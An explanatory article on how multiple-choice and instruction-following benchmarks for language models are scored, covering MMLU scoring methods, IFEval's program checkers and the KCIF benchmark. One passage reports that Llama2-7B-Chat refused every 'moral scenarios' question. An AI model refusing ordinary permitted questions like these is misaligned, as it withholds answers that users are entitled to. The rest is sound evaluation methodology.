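# Measuring whether language models follow output-format instructions on multiple-choice knowledge questions

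## How a multiple-choice question is asked and scored

Multiple-choice questions are among the most common tests of what a language model knows. A researcher gives the model a question with a few possible answers, and a program compares the reply with an answer key. The model's accuracy is the share of replies marked correct. To earn the point, a model has to pick the right answer and give it in the form the program expects, so form affects the score even on ordinary tests, where the only instruction is to answer. To measure how well a model follows instructions about how to give the answer, researchers can add a small request to the question, such as printing the answer in capital letters, or adding one to it if it is a number. A program can compute the correct output for such requests, so grading doesn't require a human or an AI judge. The KCIF benchmark of October 2024 added requests like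 these to five sets of knowledge questions.

### The question and the prompt

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *OLMES*, a proposed standard for evaluating language models, use a school science question as their example. Slightly reworded, it runs:

> Which material makes up most of Earth's core?
> A. basalt
> B. iron
> C. magma
> D. quartz

The right option has the label "B" and the answer text "iron". A human examiner would accept either, but a scoring program often accepts only one.

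The text given to a model is called the prompt. Software splits it into tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words or single characters. The model then computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To produce a reply, the software picks a token (often the most probable one), adds it to the prompt, and repeats the process.

A zero-shot prompt contains only the question, while a few-shot prompt first gives some other questions with their answers, usually five. These examples show the form of the answer as well as the task, so after five questions that each end in "Answer:" and a letter, a bare letter is a likely continuation. A researcher can also ask the model to write out its reasoning step by step before answering, which is called chain of thought.

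*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, the best-known collection of such questions, as a test of broad knowledge. It has 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Graduate and undergraduate students collected them from free online sources, including practice material for the US medical licensing examination. Random guessing scores 25%, and the largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, scored 43.9%.

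By early 2024 the leading models all scored 86 to 87% on MMLU. *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) introduced a harder successor with 12,032 questions in 14 disciplines and up to ten options each. It removed 5,886 MMLU questions that most of a panel of eight small models could answer, and added problems that need calculation or several steps of reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning raised the score of GPT-4o, the best model tested, by 19 percentage points, to 72.6%. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) lists Claude Opus 5 at 91.6%, which closes most of the remaining gap to 100%.

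### Three ways to score a reply

The original MMLU program never lets the model write anything. It ends the prompt with "Answer:", reads off the probabilities of the four labels, and takes the largest as the model's choice:

$$\hat{y}=\arg\max_{\ell\,\in\,\{A,B,C,D\}} p(\ell\mid x)$$

where $x$ is the prompt. This is closed-set scoring. The program ignores every other token in the vocabulary, so an invalid output is impossible. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, a blog post from the company behind a popular ranking of open models, has an example in which the most probable next token is the word "Zygote". Left to write, the model would have produced nonsense. It still gets the point, because the right letter outranks the other three.

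A program can instead score the answer texts. In the usual version, cloze scoring, the prompt contains the question without its options. The program appends each answer text $a$ in turn and adds up the log-probabilities of its $n$ tokens:

$$\log P(a\mid q)=\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log p(a_j\mid q,a_1,\dots,a_{j-1})$$

An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each below one, so longer answers tend to score lower. A one-token answer with probability 0.4 scores higher than a six-token answer whose tokens each have probability 0.8, since $0.8^6$ is about 0.26. Dividing the sum of the log-probabilities by the number of tokens reverses that result, and most programs apply some correction of this kind. Other distortions are harder to remove. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (Robinson, Rytting and Wingate, 2022) points out that a string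 can be improbable as English and still be the right answer, and gives a line from *Macbeth* as an example. A model also cannot interpret an option like "none of the above" if it is not shown the other options.

Generation scoring lets the model write and then checks what it wrote. Its strictest form is exact match, which gives a point only if the output equals the expected string after some light clean-up, such as trimming spaces. When the model reasons first, the program also needs a step of answer extraction to find the final answer inside the longer text. The MMLU-Pro program searches for the phrase "answer is" followed by a letter, then for "Answer:" followed by a letter, and if both searches fail it picks an option at random. A model that knew everything but always worded its conclusion some other way would score little more than one in ten. (Studies from 2025 and 2026 measured how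 many points faulty extraction costs in practice.)

The choice of scoring method depends partly on whether researchers have access to a model's token probabilities. Mai and Liang, in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, explain that Stanford's HELM project moved to generated letters because many commercial services, including the one for Claude 3, do not return these probabilities. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a test of advanced mathematics, ranks answers by probability for open-weight models and uses generated text for closed ones. *Global PIQA* (2025), a commonsense test in over 100 languages, instead chooses the method by how a model was trained, with cloze scoring for base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, and generation for the rest. Two models in the same results table may therefore have been scored differently.

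### The MMLU dispute of June 2023

Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard ranked openly released models on several tests, including MMLU. In June 2023, users noticed that LLaMA, Meta's model family, scored far lower on the leaderboard than in Meta's paper. Hugging Face's staff ran eight models through three programs, each meant to compute the MMLU score: the original code from Berkeley, Stanford's HELM, and the LM Evaluation Harness from the non-profit lab EleutherAI, which the leaderboard used.

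| Model | HELM | Harness | Original |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 0.637 | 0.488 | 0.636 |
| LLaMA-30B | 0.583 | 0.457 | 0.584 |
| Falcon-40B | 0.571 | 0.527 | 0.558 |
| LLaMA-13B | 0.471 | 0.377 | 0.470 |
| LLaMA-7B | 0.339 | 0.342 | 0.351 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.278 | 0.350 | 0.254 |
| RedPajama-7B | 0.275 | 0.340 | 0.269 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 0.256 | 0.333 | 0.262 |

The original program compared the model's probabilities for the four answer letters. HELM required the model to generate the right letter, so "Zygote" would have scored zero. The Harness compared the probabilities of whole lines, including both label and answer text, such as "C. The second pharyngeal arch". LLaMA-65B ranked first under the original program and HELM, but its score was about 15 points lower under the Harness, where Falcon-40B ranked first. Falcon-7B ranked last of the eight models under the original program and fifth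 under the Harness.

Hugging Face did not isolate the cause, but the pattern in the table suggests one. Under the letter-based programs, the three weakest models score close to 25%, about what guessing would give. Under the Harness, they score between 33% and 35%, while the strong models' scores fall. Gu and colleagues later found a similar pattern with cloze scoring on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. The weakest eight of their fifteen models were near chance with letters and above it with answer texts, whereas Llama3-70B scored 93.7% with letters and 69.0% with answer texts. Weak models can apparently identify some correct answers by their text but not by their letter. For a strong model, scoring the full text mostly adds noise from wording and length. The parallel is imperfect because the Harness, unlike cloze scoring, showed the options in its prompt.

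The scoring rule cannot explain every difference in the table. If the right letter is the most probable of all tokens, it is also the most probable of the four labels, so with identical prompts a model could never score higher under HELM than under the original program. But Falcon-7B scored 0.278 under HELM and 0.254 under the original program. Something else must have differed, perhaps the small changes in prompt wording (HELM put "Question:" before each question) or the order of the five examples.

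EleutherAI's contributors rewrote the Harness to follow the original program, and Hugging Face began recomputing its leaderboard. This made the scores comparable but did not show which score most closely reflected what the models knew.

### Matching an answer to its label

Letter-based scoring requires a model to connect each answer text with the symbol beside it, an ability Robinson and colleagues call multiple choice symbol binding. One way to test for it is to reorder the options. Given pizza, lollipop and French beans in that order, GPT-3 favoured A, which was pizza. When the order was reversed, it still favoured A, which was now French beans.

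Models differ widely in this skill, so changing the scoring method can raise one model's score and lower another's. On OpenBookQA, another set of science questions, GPT-3 scored 57.4% with the best form of cloze scoring and 41.4% with labels. Codex, a version of GPT-3 further trained on computer code, scored 65.6% with cloze scoring and 83.0% with labels.

Neither comparison fully separates binding from knowledge, because the questions still require some science. In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) removed that requirement by putting the answer in the prompt. For example, the prompt says that corn is yellow and then asks what colour corn is. Every model they tested could print the colour every time, but some could not reliably give its letter, and a lack of knowledge cannot explain that failure. They also tested copies of Olmo 7B saved at different points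 in its training. Accuracy on the lettered version rose from near chance to near 100% between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps, when some of those copies still did poorly on harder tests.

There is some evidence that the two steps are also separate inside the model. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) trained simple classifiers to read a model's choice from its internal activations. The classifiers could identify the chosen option as soon as the model had processed the last one, but could identify its label only shortly before output. When the researchers shuffled the labels and left the texts in place, the early signal still tracked the position of the chosen text. They studied only two fairly small models, so the result may not hold for others, but it fits the fact that a model can choose "iron" and then fail to output its label, B, correctly.

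Models trained to follow instructions can also lose points because they don't begin with the label. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the letter that closed-set scoring would pick from the first token with the answer the model then wrote. For Llama2-7B-Chat, the two differed on 51.4% of MMLU questions, even though the prompt asked for a single letter. Such models may open with "Sure" or decline to answer. A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), found that Gemma-7B scored 30.2% by first token and 50.8% by its written answer. It also found that models tended to repeat the answer text unless the prompt explicitly required a letter. Mai and Liang similarly found that Claude 3 replied in full sentences, despite five examples to the contrary, until they added the line "Answer with only a single letter."

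### What one accuracy figure mixes together

In *Models Know Models Best*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models with both labels and cloze scoring and found that the better format depends on the task. On MMLU, the models averaged 63.6% with labels and 40.1% with cloze scoring. On HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most plausible continuation of a passage, they averaged 34.4% with labels and 70.8% with cloze scoring.

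The choice between cloze scoring and labels can reverse an experiment's result. In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) compressed small models by storing their weights at lower precision, and measured accuracy on the same questions before and after. On a test of telling correct answers from invented ones, compression raised one model's accuracy by 9.8 points under cloze scoring but lowered it by 13.6 points with labels.

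In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) analysed the answers of 1,000 open-weight models and concluded that the overall MMLU score combines recall of facts with reasoning, and weights recall more heavily. The score also depends on the form of the answer, which has nothing to do with the subject of the question.

Llama2-7B-Chat scored 34.9% on MMLU by first token and 41.0% by its written answers, so on at least six questions in every hundred it wrote the right answer but the first-token method marked it wrong. Even when its written answers were scored, the model got zero on the "moral scenarios" subject, whatever it knew, because it refused every question. Most of the remaining lost points probably reflect missing knowledge or poor reasoning. But a wrong fact, a refusal and a "Sure" where the answer letter should be all score zero, so the accuracy figure alone can't distinguish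 them.

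## 2023: two early tests of compliance, with changed labels and with program-checked constraints

A model that prints "positive" for a favourable film review may be following the prompt or just producing the word that usually goes with such reviews, and ordinary accuracy is the same in both cases. In July 2023, researchers at Samsung and the University of Southern California separated these possibilities by changing the word the model had to print. In November, researchers at Google and Yale instead gave models constraints that a program can check, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. KCIF later drew on both ideas.

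### Changing the words for the classes

*Instruction-following Evaluation through Verbalizer Manipulation* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2023) starts from classification, where a model sorts texts into a few fixed classes. A verbalizer is the set of words that the model must print for those classes. Li and colleagues kept the texts and the answer key of existing datasets and changed only the verbalizer. For film reviews, they used these words:

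| Verbalizer | Favourable review | Unfavourable review |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | positive, 1, yes | negative, 0, no |
| Neutral | foo, bar, sfo, lax, lake, river | bar, foo, lax, sfo, river, lake |
| Unnatural | negative, 0, no | positive, 1, yes |

Each column lists alternatives in matching order, so one version of the task requires "foo" and "bar" and another requires "bar" and "foo". Li and colleagues applied the resulting twelve verbalizers to nine datasets with two classes each. Three datasets cover sentiment or emotion, three whether one sentence follows from another, two whether a pair of sentences or questions means the same thing, and one whether a statement is subjective or objective. With 100 examples for each combination of verbalizer and dataset, the test has 10,800 prompts. None includes worked examples, so a model can learn the required words only from the instruction.

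The researchers tested 15 models from four families: Google's Flan-T5, Meta's OPT-IML, the open model Vicuna, and OpenAI's models up to ChatGPT and GPT-4. Larger models generally did better with natural and neutral words. Small models lost accuracy when "foo" replaced "positive", but the strongest OpenAI models lost almost none.

With reversed words, ChatGPT scored 11.8 percentage points lower on average than with natural words, and GPT-4 scored 15.7 points lower. Flan-T5 and OPT-IML scored well below the 50% expected from guessing, and larger OPT-IML models did worse than smaller ones. The hardest version swapped the class names, so the model had to write "positive" for negative. Even ChatGPT and GPT-4 averaged only about 50% on this version.

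That average combines two very different results. On SST-2, a set of film reviews, ChatGPT scored one point higher with the label names swapped and GPT-4 scored only five points lower, so both could write "positive" for a negative review. On SICK, where the model must decide whether one sentence entails or contradicts another, ChatGPT fell by 96 points and GPT-4 by 99.

GPT-4's 99-point fall on SICK means that it got at least 99% right with the normal label names and at most 1% right with the swapped ones. A model that couldn't do the task would have scored around 50% both times. Unless its replies were unreadable, GPT-4 must have recognised nearly every entailment and contradiction but answered with the usual label despite the instruction, so the lost points don't reflect missing knowledge.

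Li and colleagues suggest that judging entailment takes more reasoning than judging sentiment, and that this also makes the swap harder to carry out. Their chain-of-thought results fit this suggestion. When the prompt added "Let's think step by step", both models improved greatly on the entailment datasets, while ChatGPT got worse on all three sentiment datasets. Even with that prompt, the averages for swapped names stayed 16.8 points (ChatGPT) and 24.3 points (GPT-4) below the averages for normal names without it. The type of task can't be the whole explanation, though, because both models handled swapped names on one paraphrase dataset, and on the other GPT-4 did too while ChatGPT's score dropped sharply.

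With only two classes, a wrong reply is also ambiguous. Suppose the prompt asks for "negative" when a review is favourable, and the model prints "positive" for a favourable review. It may have understood the review and ignored the swap, or misread the review and obeyed. Let $k$ be the probability that the model recognises the right class and $c$ the probability that it carries out the swap. If the two are independent and the model always prints one of the two words, its accuracy is

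$$A = kc + (1-k)(1-c)$$

The second term covers replies in which two errors cancel out. For a model that recognises 95% of the classes, accuracy ranges from 5% if it never swaps to 95% if it always does, so the score is a good guide to compliance. If the model is guessing, $k$ is 0.5 and accuracy is 50% whatever the value of $c$. Accuracy with swapped names therefore measures compliance only on tasks that the model can already do.

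Neutral words are less ambiguous in one respect, because a model that prints "positive" when told to print "foo" has plainly ignored the instruction. Li and colleagues reported only accuracy, however, which counts that reply the same as a wrong class. Their design is still in use: *Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies twelve sets of verbalizers to the same nine datasets. (Tests from 2025 and 2026 set up a similar conflict by asking for a wrong option.)

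### Constraints that a program can check

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, built a benchmark, IFEval, from instructions that can be checked objectively. For example, people can agree on whether a reply contains a comma, but may disagree about whether its tone is funny. Some of the 25 types of instruction concern length, such as a minimum number of words or sentences. Others require or forbid certain keywords, set the language of the reply, or ask for all capitals, a title in double angular brackets, a postscript or valid JSON (a standard data format).

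The researchers wrote each prompt by attaching one to three randomly chosen instructions to a basic request such as "write an essay". Random combinations can contradict each other, for example by asking for five paragraphs in under 20 words, so they used a language model to find and remove illogical prompts. They then had a model reword the rest, so that the test would not depend on one phrasing, and edited every prompt by hand. The final set has 541 prompts.

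Each type of instruction has its own short checking program. Under strict scoring, the program checks the reply exactly as the model wrote it, which can be too harsh. For example, if a prompt asks for an email that ends with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that sentence in bold, the asterisks that mark bold type make the reply fail the check.

Loose scoring therefore checks eight versions of the reply and accepts it if any of them passes. One version is the original, and the others remove the asterisks, the first line, the last line, or some combination of these. This avoids penalizing a model for opening with "Sure, here it is:", but a reply over the word limit may also pass once its first line is removed. In its published code, Google Research describes the loose result as an upper bound.

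Zhou and colleagues also score compliance both by instruction and by prompt. One of their prompts asks how tall a colt will be in three years, and tells the model to put a line of three asterisks between the reasoning and the answer and to end with a postscript that starts with "P.P.S". A model that writes the postscript but leaves out the line gets half of the available credit on the instruction-level score. It gets none on the prompt-level score, which requires the model to follow every instruction in a prompt.

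The paper reports results for GPT-4 and for PaLM 2 S, a small version of Google's model of the time:

| Model | Prompt, strict | Prompt, loose | Instruction, strict | Instruction, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 76.89% | 79.30% | 83.57% | 85.37% |
| PaLM 2 S | 43.07% | 46.95% | 55.76% | 59.11% |

Zhou and colleagues warn against comparing the two models directly because they differ so much in size. The figures are also a poor guide to today's models, but they do show how much the scoring rule matters. GPT-4 failed 125 of the 541 prompts under strict scoring. Loose scoring passed 13 of those, so bold type and polite openings account for only about a tenth of its failures. Its score differed by more than six points depending on whether prompts or instructions were counted. Some later papers, including *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026), report the average of all four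 figures, which for GPT-4 would be 81.3%, so an "IFEval score" given without further detail could be any of the four or their average.

### How a false answer earns full marks

One IFEval prompt states that a + b + c = 30, b = 10 and c = 5, and asks whether a is 20. The model must reply "My answer is yes.", "My answer is no." or "My answer is maybe." Since a is 15, the right reply is no. The checker for this type of instruction looks for one of the three phrases, with these results:

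| Reply | Correct? | Passes? |
|---|---|---|
| My answer is no. | yes | yes |
| My answer is yes. | no | yes |
| My answer is maybe. | no | yes |
| No, a is 15. | yes | no |

The prompt's only instruction is to use the set phrase, so "My answer is yes." gets full marks on all four scores, while correctly stating that a is 15 without the phrase gets zero, even under loose scoring.

The checker has no answer key, so it cannot judge whether an answer is correct. In Google Research's *instructions test*, a file of test cases for the checkers, the program that checks for set phrases receives only the reply, with no information about the question. Another case is a reply that introduces a "funny and wrong answer", that the radius of a unit circle is 0, and ends with a postscript. The expected result is a pass because the checker looks only for the postscript.

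A reply may pass without attempting the task. *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a prompt that asks for a story and sets a condition on how often the letter "i" appears. The checker only counts the letter, so a single-letter reply can pass. The scoring code does reject empty replies, which would otherwise pass any check that bans commas.

Ignoring content is useful in a test of compliance alone. A model can't lose points on the equation for bad arithmetic, so a failure there means that it did not use the phrase. But the score doesn't measure whether an answer in the required form is also useful.

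### Program checks and AI judges

A short program can't check many of the things people ask for, such as a summary that suits a child or an argument that is consistent, so other benchmarks of the period used a strong language model as the judge. FollowBench, first released in 2023, has open-ended instructions at five levels of difficulty. *Self-play with Execution Feedback* (2024) explains that these instructions need a judge such as GPT-4. The same approach later made it possible to test compliance with requests from real users. *WildIFEval* (2025) collected 24,731 different constraints from conversations on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, and used a model to judge whether replies met them.

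A judge's errors affect the score. Zhou and colleagues point out that a judge with serious limitations will give misleading verdicts. *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models* adds that verdicts may be inaccurate and inconsistent on subjective points such as logical consistency.

A model judge's results are also hard to reproduce. Li and colleagues note that OpenAI's service could return different results for the same input, even though they had set it to minimise randomness. They used the service to run the models under test, but a judge run on it could likewise pass a reply once and fail it the next time. Later researchers may also be unable to use the same version of the judge. A checking program can be rerun years later at almost no cost and will give the same verdict on the same text.

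The verdict can still be wrong. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025), which introduced a revised version called IFEval++, found that some of the original items were faulty. One prompt asked for the character "#" at least four times, but its checker could count only the letters a to z. Such an error recurs identically on every run, and anyone who reads the code can find and fix it.

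Researchers also have to agree on which text to check. Many recent models write out their reasoning before the final answer, and a comma in the reasoning can break a ban on commas even if the final answer contains none. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) warns that scores are not comparable between runs that check the reasoning and runs that check only the final answer. Despite such problems, IFEval became the most popular benchmark of its kind, according to *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025), which introduced a successor called IFBench.

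### Correct and in the requested form

IFEval doesn't check whether an answer is right. Li and colleagues' accuracy score requires both the right class and the requested word, but it doesn't distinguish choosing the wrong class from failing to use the requested word.

*ChEF* (2023), a set of tests for models that process images as well as text, came closer to separating instruction following from knowledge. It told the model to answer multiple-choice questions with new labels, such as "Smith", "Johnson", "Williams" and "Jones", in place of A, B, C and D. It then compared each new reply with the same model's original answer. If the model had first chosen B, "Johnson" earned the point, even if the right answer was C. This largely removes knowledge from the score, since a model could get every question wrong and still score 100%. However, a model that changes its answer between the two runs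 loses points even if it uses the new labels as instructed.

None of these scores measures the share of replies that are both correct and in the requested form, and that share can't be calculated from separate scores for knowledge and compliance. A model that is right on 80% of items and follows the instruction on 80% of the same items could do both on anywhere from 60% to 80% of them.

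## October 2024: simple instructions attached to five knowledge datasets

In October 2024, Murthy, Kumar and two colleagues at IBM released a benchmark that checks both the answer and its form with a single string comparison. *Evaluating the Instruction-following Abilities of Language Models using Knowledge Tasks* takes existing multiple-choice questions and adds an instruction to change the answer in a simple way, such as printing it backwards. A program makes the same change to the correct answer in advance, and a model gets the point if its final output matches the result.

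The researchers revised their paper in 2025 and published it as *KCIF* (Murthy, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) in May 2026 at LREC, a conference on language resources. KCIF, also the name of the benchmark, stands for Knowledge-Conditioned Instruction Following. In 2024 they mainly wanted to fill the gap left by tests such as IFEval. In the 2026 version they argue more broadly that researchers should study knowledge and instruction following together.

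One of their prompts attaches an instruction about letter case to a question from Winogrande, a set of sentences with a missing word. Shortened and reworded, it runs:

> Fill the blank with option A or B. Print the text of the correct option in alternate case, with the first character in uppercase. Do not print the label. Think step by step, and finish with "Response:" and your final output.
>
> The wooden doors at my friend's work are worse than the wooden desks at mine, because the ___ material is stronger.
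> A. doors
> B. desks

The expected output is "Response:DeSkS". A model that prints "DoOrS" followed the instruction but chose the wrong option, and one that prints "desks" chose the right option but left it unchanged. Both get zero, though KCIF separately sorts such errors by cause.

### Five datasets in two sizes

Murthy and colleagues took their questions from five datasets that other researchers already used to test models:

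| Dataset | Task | Options | Full version | Lite version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Answer questions in 14 subjects | up to 10 | 2,100 | 350 |
| MathQA | Solve a mathematical word problem | 5 | 1,500 | 150 |
| BoolQ | Answer a true-or-false question about a passage | 2 | 1,500 | 150 |
| PIQA | Choose the more plausible way to do something physical | 2 | 1,500 | 150 |
| Winogrande | Choose the word that fills a blank | 2 | 1,267 | 150 |
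| Total | | | 7,867 | 950 |

For the Full version, they drew questions at random, up to 150 for each MMLU-Pro subject. They say they sampled 1,500 questions from each of the other datasets, but their own counts show only 1,267 for Winogrande. They also describe MathQA as having four options, although the MathQA prompts they print list five. The Lite version is a random subset of the Full one, with 25 questions for each MMLU-Pro subject, and is meant to let people test models with fewer resources.

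Each question appears many times, each time with a different instruction. This gives 110,595 prompts in the Full version and 14,082 in the Lite version, not counting the baseline instructions.

More than half of the questions (4,267 of 7,867) have two options, so a model that guesses will get about half of those right. A correct answer on BoolQ, PIQA or Winogrande is therefore weaker evidence of knowledge than a correct answer on MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options per question.

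### Four design principles

Murthy and colleagues set four rules for their instructions and benchmark. An instruction should be clear enough that people who follow it agree on the output, since a model can't be expected to succeed where people disagree. It should need no complex reasoning, so that small models have a fair chance. It should have one fixed output, which a program can compute from the right answer, the options or both. The benchmark should cover varied knowledge tasks and be easy to extend.

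Clear wording is especially important when a program scores the answers. If an instruction has two reasonable readings, an exact-match program accepts only the one its author intended, so a model that follows the other loses the point, even though a human judge can accept both.

### The two baseline instructions

The simplest prompts have no attached instruction. In one kind, the model must print the label of the right option. For example, in one MathQA question, a 20% cut in the price of salt lets a buyer get 2 kg more for 100 rupees, and the model must find the original price per kilogram. The options are 12.6, 12.1, 12.5, 12.4 and 12.7, and the expected output is "c".

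In the other kind, the model prints the answer text without its label. One PIQA question asks how to avoid spilling paint when loading a brush. The right option is a 31-word sentence about putting a rubber band around the can, and the model has to reproduce all of it. The sentence mentions "excess glue" on the brush, though its writer evidently meant paint. A model that corrected the mistake would fail, because Murthy and colleagues penalize even helpful corrections to an option's wording.

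Murthy and colleagues point out that printing the text requires no more knowledge than printing the label. It does require more copying, so a gap between a model's two baseline scores can come from a missing comma in a long sentence as well as from an ignored instruction. They compare the attached instructions mainly with the answer-text baseline, which removes some of this difficulty because most of those instructions also start from the answer text.

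### Changing the text or the number

KCIF has 13 attached instructions in five categories. Four of them change the letters of the right answer. The first asks for capitals, so that "can be used to line pants", the right answer to a PIQA question about wool, becomes "CAN BE USED TO LINE PANTS". The second asks for alternate case, as in "DeSkS". The third asks for the text in reverse. For a question about butcher shops, the right answer is "will decimate a full cow into digestible pieces", and the expected output is:

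> seceip elbitsegid otni woc lluf a etamiced lliw

The fourth combines reversal with alternate case.

These requests are easy to understand but can be hard to carry out. The butcher-shop answer has 47 characters including spaces, and a single wrong character loses the point. If a model got each character right 99% of the time, independently of the others, it would get the whole string right only about 62% of the time ($0.99^{47} \approx 0.62$). Reversing a word also requires a model to work out its spelling, because a single token often covers several letters. A model may therefore fail this item by misspelling the output, even if it interpreted the request correctly and had the right answer.

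The only instruction in another category is to add one to the right answer if it is a number. The rule covers dollar amounts and percentages but not answers with other words or units. A MathQA question asks for the length in metres of a bridge that a man crosses in 15 minutes at 5 km/h. The answer is 1250, which this instruction would change to 1251.

Three more instructions change how the answer is formatted. One requires two decimal places, so the answer to the bridge question becomes "1250.00". Another requires numbers to be written in words, and its prompt includes the example "thirty-two" for 32. The last is to append a given string to the answer without a space. On a Winogrande question whose answer is "paper", the expected output is "paperENDOFRESPONSE".

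### Working with the list of options

Three instructions use the wrong options, so the model has to identify the right one in order to leave it out. For a MathQA question about the perimeter of a sector of a circle, the options are 81.6, 85.9, 90, 92 and 95 cm, and the first is correct. Told to sort the incorrect options in ascending order, the model should print:

> ['85.9 cm', '90 cm', '92 cm', '95 cm']

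The second instruction tells the model to list the incorrect options and add one to each number. The printed example comes from BoolQ and asks whether Bradley Cooper's *A Star Is Born* is a remake. The right answer is "True", so the expected output is "['False']", which contains no number to increase.

The third calls for a string made of the last character of each incorrect option. On a Winogrande question with the options Logan and Brett, where Brett is correct, the output should be "n", the last letter of Logan.

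The remaining two instructions apply to every option, regardless of which is correct. One asks for the last character of each option, so the options "Megan" and "Lindsey" give "ny". The other asks the model to sort the options first. A model can follow either instruction without reading the question, so a failure can't come from missing knowledge of the subject. This makes the two instructions a useful control for the other eleven.

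Some items that should depend on the right answer can be passed without knowing it. Murthy and colleagues attach an instruction to all 1,500 BoolQ questions that asks for a string made from the last letter of the wrong option. "True" and "False" both end in "e", so the correct output is always "e", and a model can produce it even if it has the wrong answer to the question. The same thing can happen on PIQA, whose two options often differ by only a few words in the middle. Of the six PIQA questions printed in the 2024 paper, five have options that end in the same letter.

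The instruction to sort the incorrect options has a similar weakness. When a question has two options, only one is incorrect, so there is nothing to sort. The instruction therefore tests sorting only on MMLU-Pro and MathQA, which supply 3,600 of its 7,867 items. On the other items, it tests whether the model can identify the incorrect option and print it as a list.

### Instructions that leave the answer unchanged

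KCIF deliberately includes many items whose instruction has no effect on the answer, which Murthy and colleagues call distractors. For example, a PIQA question asks how to winterize windows, and the correct answer is to put weather stripping around them. The attached instruction is to add one if the answer is a number, so the model should print the sentence unchanged. MathQA questions whose correct option is "none of these" work the same way. Since the expected output is identical to that of the answer-text baseline, a model that passes the baseline and fails here has been distracted by an instruction it should have ignored.

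Adding up their counts for each dataset gives the following totals for the Full version:

| Attached instruction | Applies | No effect |
|---|---|---|
| Print in capitals | 7,867 | 0 |
| Print in alternate case | 7,867 | 0 |
| Reverse | 7,867 | 1 |
| Reverse and alternate case | 6,907 | 2,666 |
| Add one to a numeric answer | 2,462 | 7,295 |
| Print a number to two decimal places | 3,847 | 7,489 |
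| Print a number in words | 2,176 | 7,698 |
| Append a string | 7,867 | 0 |
| Sort the incorrect options | 7,867 | 0 |
| List the incorrect options, adding one to numbers | 7,117 | 0 |
| String from the incorrect options | 7,867 | 1 |
| String from all options | 7,867 | 0 |
| Sort all options, then make a string | 7,867 | 0 |
| Total | 85,445 | 25,150 |

The main table in the 2024 paper gives only the sum of the two columns, which can mislead. For example, it lists 9,874 items for printing a number in words, but the model has a number to write out in only 2,176 of them.

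For MathQA, Murthy and colleagues count 1,500 questions to which adding one applies and another 928 to which it doesn't. No question can belong to both groups, so at least some of the no-effect questions must come from outside the original sample of 1,500. Comparing scores between the two groups therefore partly measures differences between the questions. A fair test of a no-effect instruction compares its score with the baseline score on the same questions.

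The 2,666 items for reversed alternate case fit the definition poorly. They include 1,500 from MathQA, where many answers are numbers. Digits have no upper or lower case, but their order can still be reversed, so 1250 should become 0521. A model that printed 1250 unchanged would have ignored the part of the instruction that it could have followed. These items should be treated separately from the sentence about weather stripping, where doing nothing is plainly right.

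### The human check

To test whether their instructions were clear, Murthy and colleagues first followed each one by hand and rewrote it until they all got the same output. They then gave 75 items, covering all instruction types and datasets, to two computer science researchers, who gave the same response on 70 of them (93.33%). One researcher was correct on 74 items (98.67%) and the other on 71 (94.67%).

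The two people made five errors between them and disagreed on five items, so they never got the same item wrong. If an instruction had been obviously misleading, both would probably have misread it at least once. This is good evidence that most of the instructions are clear to a careful reader, and that the low scores of some models aren't simply the result of impossible requests.

However, 75 items are too few to find rarer faults. Thirteen attached instructions and two baseline instructions, each combined with five datasets, make exactly 75 combinations, so there may have been only one item for each. If the key were wrong for one in ten items of a combination, checking only one would miss the fault nine times out of ten. Computer science researchers may also be quicker than most people to guess what a programmer meant by a list or a string.

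Murthy and colleagues attribute the human errors to two causes. Some were slips in long outputs, especially when a PIQA sentence had to appear in reversed alternate case, so people also find that instruction hard to carry out without mistakes. The only failure to follow an instruction, they report, was rounding a number instead of truncating it to two decimal places. But the printed prompt asks only for the number "in two decimal places", which most people would take to mean rounding. If the answer key does truncate, 2.346 has to become 2.34, and a researcher who wrote 2.35 would be marked wrong despite reading the prompt reasonably.

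### Prompts and keys that disagree

A MathQA question about three people's incomes has the options 124 %, 120 %, 96 %, 90 % and 64 %. The attached instruction is to "sort the list of options using their values, in alphabetical order", and then to join their last characters, skipping special characters such as punctuation. The printed key is 40604. Several ways of ordering the options are possible:

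| Order | Sequence | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabetical | 120, 124, 64, 90, 96 | 04406 |
| Numerical, ascending | 64, 90, 96, 120, 124 | 40604 |
| Numerical, descending | 124, 120, 96, 90, 64 | 40604 |
| As printed, without sorting | 124, 120, 96, 90, 64 | 40604 |

Alphabetical order compares the first characters first, so 120 comes before 64. A model that sorted alphabetically would print 04406 and lose the point, while one that didn't sort would print 40604 and get the point, because the key happens to read the same in both directions. The printed example therefore rules out alphabetical order for this item but doesn't show which order the program uses. The phrase "using their values" somewhat supports numerical order, and a human reader might well choose it, but the prompt also specifies alphabetical order.

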